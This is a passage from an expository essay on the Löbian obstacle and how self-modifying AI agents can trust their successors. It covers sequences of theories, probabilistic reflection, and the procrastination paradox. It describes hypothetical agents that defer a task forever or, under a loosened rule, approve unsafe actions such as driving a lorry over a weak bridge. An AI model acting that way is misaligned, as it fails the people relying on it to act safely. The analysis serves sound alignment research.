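Critch's result assumes that proving a proof exists takes a proof longer than the original by at most a constant factor. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound, which is enough for the theorem. Under this bound, the length of the second proof grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the first.

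The size of the threshold matters more when applying the result to a real machine. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how many symbols the proof of P may need if the proof of □P → P has a given number of symbols. It also lists the problem of finding an explicit value of *k* above which two copies of FairBot cooperate, in a specific proof system. Without figures like these, it is hard to tell whether a machine with a given amount of memory is above the threshold.

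## Can a proof-based agent avoid losing strength with each rewrite?

An agent that starts at T3 on the ladder can approve three successors, each weaker than the last, and then no more. The regress of justification suggests two alternatives, a circular chain of support and an endless one. Either would let an agent keep rewriting itself forever.

The delivery program can't avoid losing strength by switching back and forth between two systems that prove each other consistent. Suppose T and U were such systems. "T is consistent" means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in T. If that were false, some number would encode such a proof, and U could verify this by calculation. U would then contradict its own proof that T is consistent. So if U is consistent, T is too. T can prove this, and it also proves that U is consistent, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only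 an inconsistent system does that. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that the same argument rules out longer circles of systems.

According to Łełyk and Walsh, Gaifman asked whether a computer could generate an endless list of theories, each proving the next consistent, and Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay found that it could.

### An endless sequence of theories

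The obvious way to build such a chain for an agent is to number the theories upwards. U0 consists of ordinary arithmetic plus axioms stating that whatever U1 proves is true, U1 has the same axioms about U2, and so on. *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon's write-up of work by Will Sawin, shows that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though the definition looks circular because a full description of U0 requires a description of U1.

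But the theories are so alike that adding one to every index turns a proof in U0 into a proof in U1. U0 can therefore prove that any sentence about bridges provable in U0 is also provable in U1, and hence true. By Löb's theorem, U0 then proves every sentence about bridges.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this step by adding a condition to the axioms. ZFC is the standard set theory, in which mathematicians can do nearly all ordinary mathematics. Let ψ(*n*) be the statement that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The axioms of U*n* now state that *if* ψ(*n*) holds, then whatever the next theory proves is true. Each theory can prove its own condition, because checking one number is a finite calculation. But arithmetic can't prove ψ(*n*) for all numbers at once, since that would prove that ZFC is consistent, so the step from U0 to U1 fails.

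If ZFC is consistent, so are these theories. An agent using one of them can approve a successor that uses the next, whatever the form of the goal. But every theory in the sequence proves a falsehood, namely that some number encodes a contradiction in ZFC. This might never affect a program that sends out vans, but if someone offered the program a reward for finding a contradiction in ZFC, it could prove that a long enough search would succeed, and it might search forever. Łełyk and Walsh describe a very similar sequence by the logician Albert Visser, which has the same defect.

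*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a version without the falsehood, which came out of Fallenstein's work with Paul Christiano at a workshop in December 2013. Each theory Vₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom, which states that if ψ(*n*) holds, the next theory is consistent. Vₙ proves ψ(*n*) by checking the number *n*, and so proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent.

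Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for some goals. Suppose the goal is that no vehicle ever crosses a bridge too weak for it, and V*n*+1 proves that sending van 3 achieves this. If that were false, an overloaded crossing would happen on some day. Assuming that a computer could in principle simulate the roads up to that day, V*n*+1 could prove that the crossing happens by reproducing the calculation, which would contradict its first proof. So if V*n*+1 is consistent, its proofs about this goal are reliable, and V*n* can prove that they are. Fallenstein's own example of a suitable goal is "do not destroy the world".

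The proof that these theories are consistent begins by assuming that ZFC is inconsistent. There would then be a first number for which ψ fails, say 1,000. The extra axiom of V1000 would have a false condition and add nothing, so V1000 would be ordinary arithmetic. V999 would be arithmetic plus the statement that arithmetic is consistent, V998 would add the statement that V999 is consistent, and so on up to V0, 1,000 steps above arithmetic. ZFC proves that every theory built this way is consistent. It therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, V0 is consistent, or equivalently, that if V0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

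If V0 were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction. ZFC would then prove its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. Hence V0 is consistent if ZFC is. The later theories are too, because V0 would be inconsistent if V1 were, V1 would be if V2 were, and so on. Their extra axioms are then true, so all the theories are sound.

The agent still loses some strength with each rewrite. V*n* proves everything that V*n*+1 proves, and also that V*n*+1 is consistent, which V*n*+1 can't prove. But these losses don't accumulate as they do on the ladder. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and since no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, all the theories from some point on have the same one. Fallenstein conjectured that they all have the same ordinal as ordinary arithmetic. None of them proves the general statement about Goodstein sequences,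 but ordinary arithmetic doesn't either, and designers who wanted it could add it as an axiom at every stage.

The guarantee is odd because the agent can't tell how far it extends. Its designers believe that ZFC is consistent and conclude that the rewrites can go on forever. The agent can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so although it has a proof that its successor will be safe, it has no proof that every later successor will be able to approve another.

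Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that add up utility over time, as long as later utility counts for less. Suppose each day's utility is between 0 and 1, the first day has a weight of 1/2, and every later day has half the weight of the day before. The days after the tenth can then add less than 0.001 to the total. The agent wants to prove that a new plan's total over infinitely many days is at least as high as the fallback's. This is equivalent to a finite comparison for each day, in which the new plan's total up to that day, plus the most that later days could add, is at least the fallback's total up to that day. If a computer can calculate the utilities, it can check each comparison. If the agent's claim were false, some comparison would fail, and that failure could be proved in the next theory, so consistency is again sufficient.

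### What an endless sequence cannot pass on

Some goals don't have this form. For example, a manager might want there to be a day after which no van is ever late again. One late van doesn't show that this goal has failed, because that day may still be to come. Logicians call a theory 2-consistent if it proves only true sentences of the form "there is a number such that, for every number, …", where a calculation can check each case.

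Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no computer can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. A program that designs its successors by a fixed procedure generates such a list. The result also explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theories had to be unsound. If they were all sound, they would all be 2-consistent, and each would prove that the next is 2-consistent. If any theory in their sequence proves a falsehood, every earlier theory proves it too, because each theory proves that whatever the next one proves is true.

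The limit is fairly sharp, because a computer can list an endless sequence that passes on a weaker property, that of being right about sentences such as "some day the bridge will reopen". Łełyk and Walsh found that some endless sequences that no computer can list do pass on 2-consistency, depending on how one encodes the sequence in arithmetic, but these don't help an agent that has to compute its successor. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) considers a much stronger kind of soundness, which covers statements about all sets of numbers. For suitable theories with this soundness, no endless sequence exists, whether or not a computer could list it.

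These limits have some benefit, because an agent that fully trusted its successors could put off a task forever by leaving it to them, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. A more practical worry is that the known sequences of theories depend on self-reference or other special tricks. Łełyk and Walsh doubt that anyone can easily build one, if at all, from theories that mathematicians would use for other reasons.

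### A theory with an unknown number in it

Another construction of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's lets the successor keep the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to arithmetic, which stands for some whole number that no axiom specifies. The new axioms state that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory itself proves a sentence, then that sentence is true when κ is replaced by κ − 1.

Suppose the delivery program takes an action only after proving that the action is safe for κ days. It plans to keep every vehicle parked today and hand over tomorrow to a successor that uses the same theory and rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the new axioms imply that any action the successor takes will be safe for κ − 1 days, counting from tomorrow. Adding today makes κ days, so the program has the proof it needs.

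Löb's theorem doesn't turn this into a proof that every action is safe. For a sentence P that doesn't mention κ, the axioms yield "if this theory proves P, then P" only under the assumption that κ is greater than 0, which the theory never proves.

Induction on κ shows that the theory is also consistent. When κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition is false, so everything the theory proves is true for that value. When κ is 1, the axioms require that whatever the theory proves is true with 0 in place of κ, which the previous step established. The axioms are therefore also true when κ is 1, and the same reasoning applies to each larger whole number.

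The successor keeps all of its parent's theorems, but each handover shortens the period the guarantee covers by a day, although κ has no definite value that could count down to zero. The program can't use this argument to prove that its successor will be safe for 30 days, because it can't prove that κ is at least 30. But its designers can see that the theorems are true whatever number κ stands for, so the successor will be safe for 30 days or 30 million. It is also hard to say what κ refers to in the program's reasoning, since nothing in the warehouse corresponds to it.

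### Changing the logic

Other proposals change the logic. Some weak systems of arithmetic can prove their own consistency, but they give up basic assumptions, such as that any two numbers have a product. A program that multiplies speeds by times relies on that assumption.

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver keeps ordinary arithmetic and adds a new notion, "assertible". He describes systems that can prove that all their theorems are assertible, which he regards as a way of verifying their own soundness. But a consistent system of this kind can't also prove that everything assertible is true, because it could then prove that all its theorems are true, and Löb's theorem would apply as before. An agent using such a system can therefore prove that its successor's actions are assertibly safe but can't conclude from this that they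 are safe, so its users may reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

Löb's proof relies on the conditions C1, C2 and C3, so a logic without one of them may escape the theorem. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), Seth Ahrenbach argues that the most popular logics philosophers and computer scientists use to describe belief run into the obstacle, and he offers two sets of axioms that avoid it. Applied to belief, C3 is the principle that anyone who believes something also believes that they believe it, which is doubtful for people. For the delivery program, however, believing something means having a proof of it in T, and the three conditions are facts about how machines check proofs. Describing the program in a different logic wouldn't change those facts. Ahrenbach's approach seems better suited to agents whose beliefs are not simply the theorems of a formal system.

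Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, identifies another trade-off. A theory that both asserts its own truth and specifies which computer program generates its theorems is untrue, given some mild further axioms. Alexander also constructs true theories that only just avoid this combination. A theory might therefore be able to assert its own truth if it left out its own code, but this omission is awkward for a self-modifying agent, which has to read its code to change it.

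### Adding soundness as an axiom

An agent could also adopt its theory's soundness as a new axiom instead of trying to prove it, as the designers did when they built the ladder upwards. Alan Turing studied this process in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). His ladder added a statement of consistency at each stage, and he then combined all the finite stages and continued from there. Turing found that every true statement of the form "every number has this property", where a calculation can check each number, has a proof at some stage. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that repeatedly adding stronger soundness statements yields every true sentence of arithmetic.

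This apparent way round Gödel has a catch, which a simplified example shows. To state that a theory is consistent, one first has to describe the theory, for instance with a program that lists its axioms. Such a program could list the usual axioms of arithmetic while also checking Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Before listing each axiom, it would test another even number, and if it ever found a counterexample, it would add the axiom "0 = 1".

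If the conjecture is true, this program lists the usual axioms and nothing else. But the statement "the theory listed by this program is consistent" implies the conjecture, since a counterexample would make the program list "0 = 1". Someone who adds that statement as an axiom can prove Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines without learning anything about primes, because they chose this program and trusted that its theory is consistent. Turing's proof uses a more elaborate form of this trick, so his theorem guarantees that a suitable description exists but doesn't help anyone recognise it.

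The delivery program could protect itself by adding soundness statements only for theories in the description it already uses. Even so, it cannot prove in T0 that it should move up to T1. Once it has moved, it has no proof that T1 is sound and faces the same decision about T2.

### Does accepting arithmetic commit anyone to its consistency?

Some philosophers think the step from T0 to T1 involves no new trust. On their view, known as the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a theory is already committed to its consistency or soundness, even though the theory doesn't prove it. It would be strange, for example, to assert and use the axioms of arithmetic but add that they may well lead to a contradiction.

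Walter Dean argued against the thesis in *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2014). Someone might accept ordinary arithmetic because she thinks it contains exactly what people can see to be true by understanding the counting numbers. She might also think that its consistency can be established only with ideas from outside arithmetic, and that she has no reason to accept those ideas. Her position is coherent, though her reasons for accepting arithmetic don't extend beyond it. Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza (2019) take an intermediate view. They hold that everyone who accepts a theory takes on a small core of claims about truth, such as that its axioms are true, and that any further commitments depend on why the person accepted the theory.

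Nicolai and Piazza seem right that the reasons for using a theory matter. If the delivery program uses T because T's theorems have fitted its records for years, that is some evidence, but not proof, that the next theorem will fit too. If the program uses T because an engineer installed T, it may have no reason that supports anything beyond using T.

A person can also be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, as anyone who relies on a crystal ball is committed to its being reliable. Crispin Wright, in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), describes when someone is entitled to trust a claim for which she has no evidence. Her project must presuppose the claim, she must have no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to justify it must rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The soundness of T fits this description fairly well. The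 program presupposes it in every proof, has no evidence against it in its records, and would need a stronger theory to prove it. Leon Horsten reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic in *On Reflection* (2021). He argues that a person can gain a warranted belief in the consistency of a theory she already accepts by reflecting on it, without having justified that belief.

Wright's conditions are a good answer to someone who thinks it irresponsible to use T without a proof of its soundness. They are less useful for telling good systems from bad ones. Yudkowsky's backward reasoners appear to meet the conditions as well as anyone, because they presuppose their rule in everything they do, find nothing in their experience that counts against it, and could defend it only by using it.

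### Relying on soundness without proving it

In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on LessWrong, Morgan Rogers applies the idea of unproved trust to self-modifying agents. Rogers starts from the point that the symbols of a formal system mean nothing until something connects them with the world. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason correctly from its own rules and still reach false conclusions about a real game. No proof inside the system can rule out such a mismatch, so any agent that acts on its proofs already relies on an unproved belief that they are true of its surroundings. Rogers argues that the agent can extend this belief to proofs from any other source, including a successor, and that this removes the obstacle. The agent should be less than certain of the belief, test it against experience, and adapt when it fails.

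The main critic in the comments asked what the agent would do differently if it believed its own logic was sound. Let L be the agent's logic, and let L′ be L plus the belief that L is sound. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's decisions, this is the same agent that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed can't trust an agent like itself. If the belief does affect them, the agent is in effect using L′. It can then trust successors that use L, but not ones that also believe L is sound, so it still can't trust an agent like itself.

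Rogers replied that both agents could hold the extra belief while accepting only proofs in L. The critic saw two possibilities. If the parent may act on L′ and the successor only on L, the successor is weaker, which begins the loss of strength with each rewrite. If the parent must also justify its own actions in L, it can't justify handing over to the successor. Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and the original proofs but objected to their definition of trust, arguing that any definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be a bad one. The critic thought the task determined the definition, because the parent has to decide whether to put another agent in charge of something important.

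Rogers is right about a narrower case, in which an agent asks a faster machine to look for proofs. This is safe because the agent can check each proof before acting on it. But the agent would have to do this for every action, and a successor is meant to act without its parent. To allow that, the agent has to include its reliance on soundness somewhere in its decision rule.

Loosening the rule carelessly is dangerous. Suppose an action is acceptable if it achieves the goal or if T proves that it is acceptable. For any action, T can then prove from this definition that if T proves the action acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every action is acceptable, including sending the 40-tonne lorry over the weak bridge.

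Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a safer rule, which treats rewriting separately from other actions. To send out a vehicle, the program needs a proof that doing so achieves the goal. To install a successor, it needs only a proof that the successor will follow this same two-part rule. The program can prove this in T from the successor's code, without assuming that T is sound. It still relies on T's soundness, because it lets the successor act on T's proofs unsupervised, but it never has to state that T is sound. People likewise rely on modus ponens without first writing it down as a premise, which is what Carroll's Tortoise kept asking Achilles to do.

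The two-part rule requires a clear boundary between rewriting and everything else, which an agent like Emmy in *Embedded Agency* doesn't have. Attaching a new processor or building a separate computer might or might not count as rewriting. A program forbidden to make a certain change to its own code might build a device that makes the change for it. The rule also allows only successors that use T, so the program could never adopt a better theory, and any false axiom in T would pass to every later version.

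## Does Löb's theorem still hold when certainty is replaced by probability?

The ladder, the endless sequences and the two-part rule all apply to agents that act on proof. Demski told Worley that an agent with degrees of belief avoids most of these problems, because Löb's theorem has no probabilistic counterpart. Stuart Armstrong had examined the question in 2013 by replacing "provable" with "very probable" in the standard proof of the theorem and checking whether each step still worked.

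### Following the proof until it breaks

Löb's theorem says that a system that proves "if Q is provable here, then Q" also proves Q. In the probabilistic version, a reasoner gives the sentence Q a probability, Pr(Q), and is certain that if Pr(Q) is at least 0.9, then Q is true. (Any threshold above 0 would do.) If the theorem carried over, the reasoner would also have to be certain of Q.

Armstrong replaced the provability conditions C1, C2 and C3 with three that allow for small errors:

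- If the reasoner is certain of A, it is certain that Pr(A) is as close to 1 as anyone cares to specify.
- If "if A, then B" falls short of certainty by at most 0.03, and A by at most 0.04, then B falls short by at most 0.07. The same goes for other numbers, and the reasoner is certain of this.
- If Pr(A) is at least 0.96, the reasoner is nearly certain that Pr(A) is at least 0.95. It is certain of this too, and again for other numbers, but the second must always be slightly lower than the first.

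The proof also needs a self-referential sentence L, which the reasoner knows is equivalent to "if Pr(L) is at least 0.95, then Q". The errors in this table are larger than they need to be so that the arithmetic is easy to follow.

| Step | The reasoner is certain of this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pr(if L, then [if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q]) ≥ 0.97 | meaning of L, first condition |
| 2 | If Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then Pr(if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q) ≥ 0.93 | second condition |
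| 3 | If Pr(L) ≥ 0.96 and Pr(Pr(L) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.97, then Pr(Q) ≥ 0.90 | second condition |
| 4 | If Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then Pr(Pr(L) ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.97 | third condition |
| 5 | If Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then Pr(Q) ≥ 0.90 | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If Pr(L) ≥ 0.96, then Q | step 5 and the assumption about Q |

In the original proof, the line matching step 6 is the statement that L is equivalent to, so the system has proved L and can then prove Q. Here L is equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then Q", but step 6 has 0.96 in place of 0.95. The reasoner therefore has nothing that covers the case where Pr(L) is at least 0.95 but below 0.96. A smaller error in the third condition would narrow this gap, perhaps to between 0.95 and 0.9501, but the proof works only if there is no gap at all.

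The answer therefore depends on whether the reasoner can be slightly unsure of its own probabilities. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022), a paper in philosophical logic, gives a reason why it must be. The paper considers adding the principle "if I am certain of something, I am certain that I am certain of it" to some very weak axioms for probability. Take the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence". If the reasoner were certain of it, the principle would make it certain that it was certain, and hence certain that the sentence is false. It can't be certain of both, so it isn't certain of the sentence. But this argument proves the sentence, so the reasoner becomes certain of it after all, which is a contradiction. The paper adds that the principle might still be true of some reasoner, but it can't be one of that reasoner's axioms.

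### A failed proof and a false theorem

A commenter on Armstrong's analysis asked whether the probabilistic theorem might have a different proof. This was a good question because the gap shows only that one proof fails.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample. Let F be a contradiction, such as "0 = 1". The reasoner is certain that F is false, so by the first condition it is certain that Pr(not F) is above 0.99. Suppose it also knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its denial add up to 1. It is then certain that Pr(F) is below 0.01. So it is certain that if Pr(F) is at least 0.9, then F is true, because it knows that the "if" part is false. The probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would then imply that the reasoner is certain of F, even though it is certain that F is false.

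A proof system can't use this argument, because the system would then prove its own consistency. The probabilistic reasoner can take the corresponding step because the two probabilities add up to 1.

However, that rule might make the reasoner inconsistent by letting it know its own probabilities. A proof system becomes inconsistent if it gains "I never prove both a sentence and its denial" as an axiom about itself, and the same might happen here. Armstrong's counterexample shows that a consistent reasoner of this kind would violate the theorem, but not that such a reasoner could exist. One of his readers asked how anyone knew that the system was consistent.

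### The probabilistic reflection principle

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász gave the answer in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They worked on it at a week-long workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky recalls that the group spent the week proving that one version after another of Christiano's idea could not work, and found a working version a day after the workshop was due to end.

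Tarski's theorem stops a language from defining its own truth, but a language "can nevertheless contain its own 'subjective probability' function", according to the extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

So far, Pr has stood for both the function that gives the probability the reasoner assigns to each sentence and the symbol in the reasoner's language that it uses to express beliefs about those probabilities. From here on, Pr(Q) is the actual probability, and Pr('Q'), with quotation marks, is the reasoner's term for it.

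The function has to be coherent. Picture all the complete and consistent ways of settling every question that the language can express, and give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Pr(Q) is the total weight of those in which Q is true. Contradictions then get 0 and logical truths get 1. This still allows a reasoner to give rain a probability of 0.6 while being certain that it gives rain 0.2, so coherence doesn't make the symbol match the function. The reflection principle does that. For every sentence Q and all fractions *a* and *b*:

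If *a* < Pr(Q) < *b*, then Pr(*a* < Pr('Q') < *b*) = 1.

Whenever the reasoner's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions, the reasoner is certain that it lies between them. A reasoner that assigns rain a probability of 0.6 is certain that this probability is between 0.59 and 0.61, between 0.5999 and 0.6001, and so on, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.6.

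Such a reasoner provides Armstrong's counterexample directly. It assigns probability 0 to a contradiction. Since 0 lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the reasoner is certain that its probability for the contradiction is below 0.01.

### A sentence that must get exactly one half

Let H be the sentence "my probability is below one half", which is true exactly when Pr('H') is below 0.5.

Suppose the reasoner gives H a probability of 0.6. By the reflection principle, it is certain that Pr('H') is between 0.55 and 0.65. It is therefore certain that H is false, so its probability for H must be 0, not 0.6. If it instead gives H a probability of 0.4, it is certain that Pr('H') is between 0.35 and 0.45. It is then certain that H is true, so its probability for H must be 1. The same argument rules out every other value except 0.5, so Pr(H) must be exactly 0.5.

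The argument produces no contradiction at 0.5. The principle then applies only to intervals with 0.5 strictly inside them, such as 0.49 to 0.51, and each of these contains some values of Pr('H') that would make H true and others that would make it false. With strict inequalities, the reasoner can divide its belief equally between Pr('H') being slightly below 0.5 and not being below it. If the principle used "at most" in place of "less than", both ends of the interval could be 0.5. The reasoner would then be certain that Pr('H') is exactly 0.5, and therefore that H is false, which would bring back the contradiction.

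Yudkowsky's version for people is "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", and the right answer is 30 per cent for the same reason. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* (2016) gives such sentences probabilities that converge on the number they mention. *How to express self-referential probability* describes a rival approach in which some sentences have only a range of possible values, such as anything from 0 to 1.

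The opposite sentence, "my probability is above one half", is less constrained. If the reasoner gives the sentence probability 1, it is certain that the sentence's probability is above one half, and so it is consistently certain of the sentence. Probabilities of 0 and exactly one half work equally well. In ordinary logic, Löb's theorem settles the corresponding case, because it implies that a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is provable" is provable. According to a blogger, qmaurmann (2014) looked for a probabilistic version of the theorem in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* in the hope of settling the probabilistic case.

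### Why such a reasoner can exist

It is easy to give H a probability that satisfies the principle, but a language contains infinitely many sentences about probabilities, many of them about one another. Christiano and his co-authors proved that if the starting theory is consistent, some coherent function satisfies the principle for all of them at once.

Any coherent function that assigns probability 1 to the theory's theorems can be described accurately in the reasoner's language. The description states, for every sentence, that its probability lies between *a* and *b*, for all *a* and *b* on either side of the probability the function actually assigns. Each such function has a collection, which contains all the coherent functions that assign probability 1 to its description. A function is usually not in its own collection, since it may assign very inaccurate probabilities to statements about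 its own probabilities. A function that belongs to its own collection satisfies the reflection principle.

The case of H alone shows why there must be one. Suppose the first function gives H the probability *x*. If *x* is below one half, every function that is certain of the description gives H a probability of 1. If *x* is above one half, every such function gives it 0. If *x* is exactly one half, the description doesn't settle H, so any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of this is a step with a vertical drop at one half. The line on which the new probability equals the old one crosses the drop at its midpoint. A principle with "at most" would remove the drop and leave a gap between 1 and 0, where the line could pass through without meeting the graph.

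Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing whenever the collections are never empty, each contains every mixture of its members, and the graph includes its own limits. The proof uses a version for infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* goes through the argument and notes which parts of the topology its writer had not yet learned.

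### How much of Demski's claim survives

Demski was right that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilities. Some coherent reasoners violate the probabilistic version, so a reasoner can hold precise and accurate beliefs about its own probabilities without having to believe everything. He also thought this makes a self-modifying agent much better off, but the absence of a contradiction isn't enough to show that.

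The fixed-point theorem proves that a suitable function exists but gives no way to calculate it. No computer could calculate it exactly, because it assigns 1 to every sentence that arithmetic proves and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. As one reply to Yudkowsky's announcement pointed out, no program can even put all the provable sentences above one half and all the refutable ones below it. Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until there was a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

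Later work on a simpler device makes some progress. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) describes an oracle that answers questions such as "is the probability that this program returns 1 greater than 0.7?", even when the program consults the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) again uses Kakutani's theorem to obtain an oracle, this time for limit-computable reasoning, in which a program makes a series of guesses that approach the right answer but may never be able to tell how close it is. This improves on a proof that shows only existence, but a delivery program that has to send out a van today must still act on its current guess.

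### Does the reasoner really describe itself?

A reader of the first draft noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivial. It covered only sentences that didn't mention probabilities, so a function whose only values were 0 and 1 would have satisfied it. The authors replied that the statement had a misprint and that the proof established the stronger claim. The reader also complained that nothing in the language defines the function; only the reflection principle connects the symbol to it.

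In a 2013 comment, Demski worried that because the principle is only a one-way implication, a reasoner might satisfy it trivially by being certain of every claim about its own probabilities. Christiano answered that coherence prevents this, because a coherent reasoner can't be certain both that a number is above 0.7 and that it is below 0.7. It also follows that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "Pr('Q') is between 0.6 and 0.7, inclusive", then Pr(Q) is actually in that range. Demski was satisfied with this answer.

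Armstrong found that the reasoner must be certain of a falsehood about itself. Let J be the statement "my probability for J is below 1". If the reasoner gave J a probability below 1, it would be certain that it did, so it would be certain of J and give it 1. That is a contradiction, so it must give J exactly 1, which makes J false. The reasoner thinks that its probability for J is below 1 but above 0.99, 0.9999 and every other fraction less than 1. Christiano accepted that the reasoner can be wrong about its own probabilities by an infinitesimal amount, one smaller than every positive fraction. He compared this to writing code, where he never relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

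The comparison seems fair for most purposes. No decision about a bridge turns on the difference between 1 and a number infinitesimally below it.

A more serious limit is that the reasoner can't be certain that its own reflection principle holds of it for every sentence and every interval, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* goes further and shows that a coherent function satisfying the principle must give probability 0 to the joint claim that it is coherent and that a principle of this kind, stated inside its own language, holds of it. This rules out giving the claim a small probability and then building on it by conditioning, as had been hoped, because conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. The post also reports, without a proof, that a function can be certain of both parts of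 the claim if it doesn't satisfy the original principle.

This is still an improvement on T, which could prove "if T proves this sentence, then it is true" only for sentences it could already prove. The probabilistic reasoner is accurate about each individual sentence, and certain that it is. It can also combine any finite number of these beliefs, so it can handle a fixed list of ten routes. The Vingean principle requires more, because the agent's argument has to cover choices that it hasn't listed.

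### Consistent and still untrustworthy

A reasoner can also know its own probabilities without those probabilities being good. The existence proof works for any consistent theory, including one with the false axiom that every bridge can carry 100 tonnes. A reasoner built on that theory would know very precisely how confident it was about sending the lorry across. Yudkowsky's backward reasoners could likewise know their own expectations perfectly and keep expecting the wrong things.

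The principle doesn't even guarantee sensible choices, as a commenter on the announcement showed. Let K be the sentence "K has a probability below 0.1", to which the agent must assign a probability of exactly 0.1. The agent can take £5 or a gamble that pays £10 if K is false and nothing if K is true. The gamble is worth £9 on average. But suppose the agent judges each option by what is likely given that it takes that option, and is certain it will take the £5. Its probability of gambling is then at most infinitesimal, and the reflection principle doesn't limit what it believes about K given that it gambles. It may believe that K would then be more likely true than not, which would make the gamble worth less than £5. The agent therefore takes the £5, which confirms its certainty that it would.

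### The procrastination paradox

An agent can also trust its successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares imagine one whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button, no matter when. Each day the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same position the next day, with the same code.

The agent considers doing nothing today. It reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or have found a sound argument that somebody will press it later. Either way, somebody presses the button, so waiting does no harm. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

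The error is easy to miss because each day's conclusion would be correct if the next day's were. But the chain of support never reaches an agent that acts. Circular justification would have the same fault, but here each conclusion depends on a later one, without end.

In the formal version, the agent uses a theory that asserts its own soundness, and Löb's theorem already makes any such theory inconsistent. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't trust its successor's proofs, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as set theory's solution to the procrastination paradox. Anyone who removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox some other way.

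Some constructions for proof-based agents fail this test. According to the post *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless sequence of theories, with its condition about ZFC, is vulnerable to the paradox. Yudkowsky (2013) describes a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that helps to explain why. If each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, then the theories can be true only of number systems that contain extra numbers, larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent with such a theory may prove that somebody presses the button on day *n* for some number *n*, even though nobody presses it on any day with an ordinary number.

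The theory with the unknown number κ avoids the problem, because an agent that can't prove κ is greater than 0 has no proof that leaving the button to its successor will work. The sequence in which each theory proves only the consistency of the next also avoids it, because a consistent theory may still prove a false statement that something good will eventually happen.

### Does it return when agents use probabilities?

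Fallenstein found that the theorem still holds. Fallenstein and Soares report that Christiano's system, which was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox "in almost the same form" as systems based on proof. The details are in a short technical report by Fallenstein, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) lists as "Procrastination in probabilistic logic".

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* works through a closely related version with one agent for each day. Each agent must press a button if it assigns a probability below 1 to some later agent pressing it. Otherwise, it may choose whether to press it. Suppose Monday's agent thought there was only a 0.9 chance that anyone from Tuesday on would press the button. It would have to press the button itself. The probability that someone presses it from Monday on would then be 1, so Sunday's agent would not have to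 press it.

The same argument applies on every day. Let *p* be the probability that somebody presses the button on a given day or later. If *p* were below 1, the probability for the following day or later would also be below 1, since it can't be higher than *p*. The agent for the given day would then press the button for certain, making *p* equal to 1, which is a contradiction. So *p* is 1 on every day, and every agent is certain that somebody will press the button. But no agent has to press it, and the probability of pressing can consistently be 0 on each separate day.

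This could not happen with only 30 days, because 30 probabilities of 0 add up to 0. With infinitely many days, coherence alone doesn't rule it out, because any finite number of the claims "nobody presses it on day 1", "nobody presses it on day 2" and so on are compatible with somebody pressing it at some point. The proof for Christiano's logic is similar but not identical.

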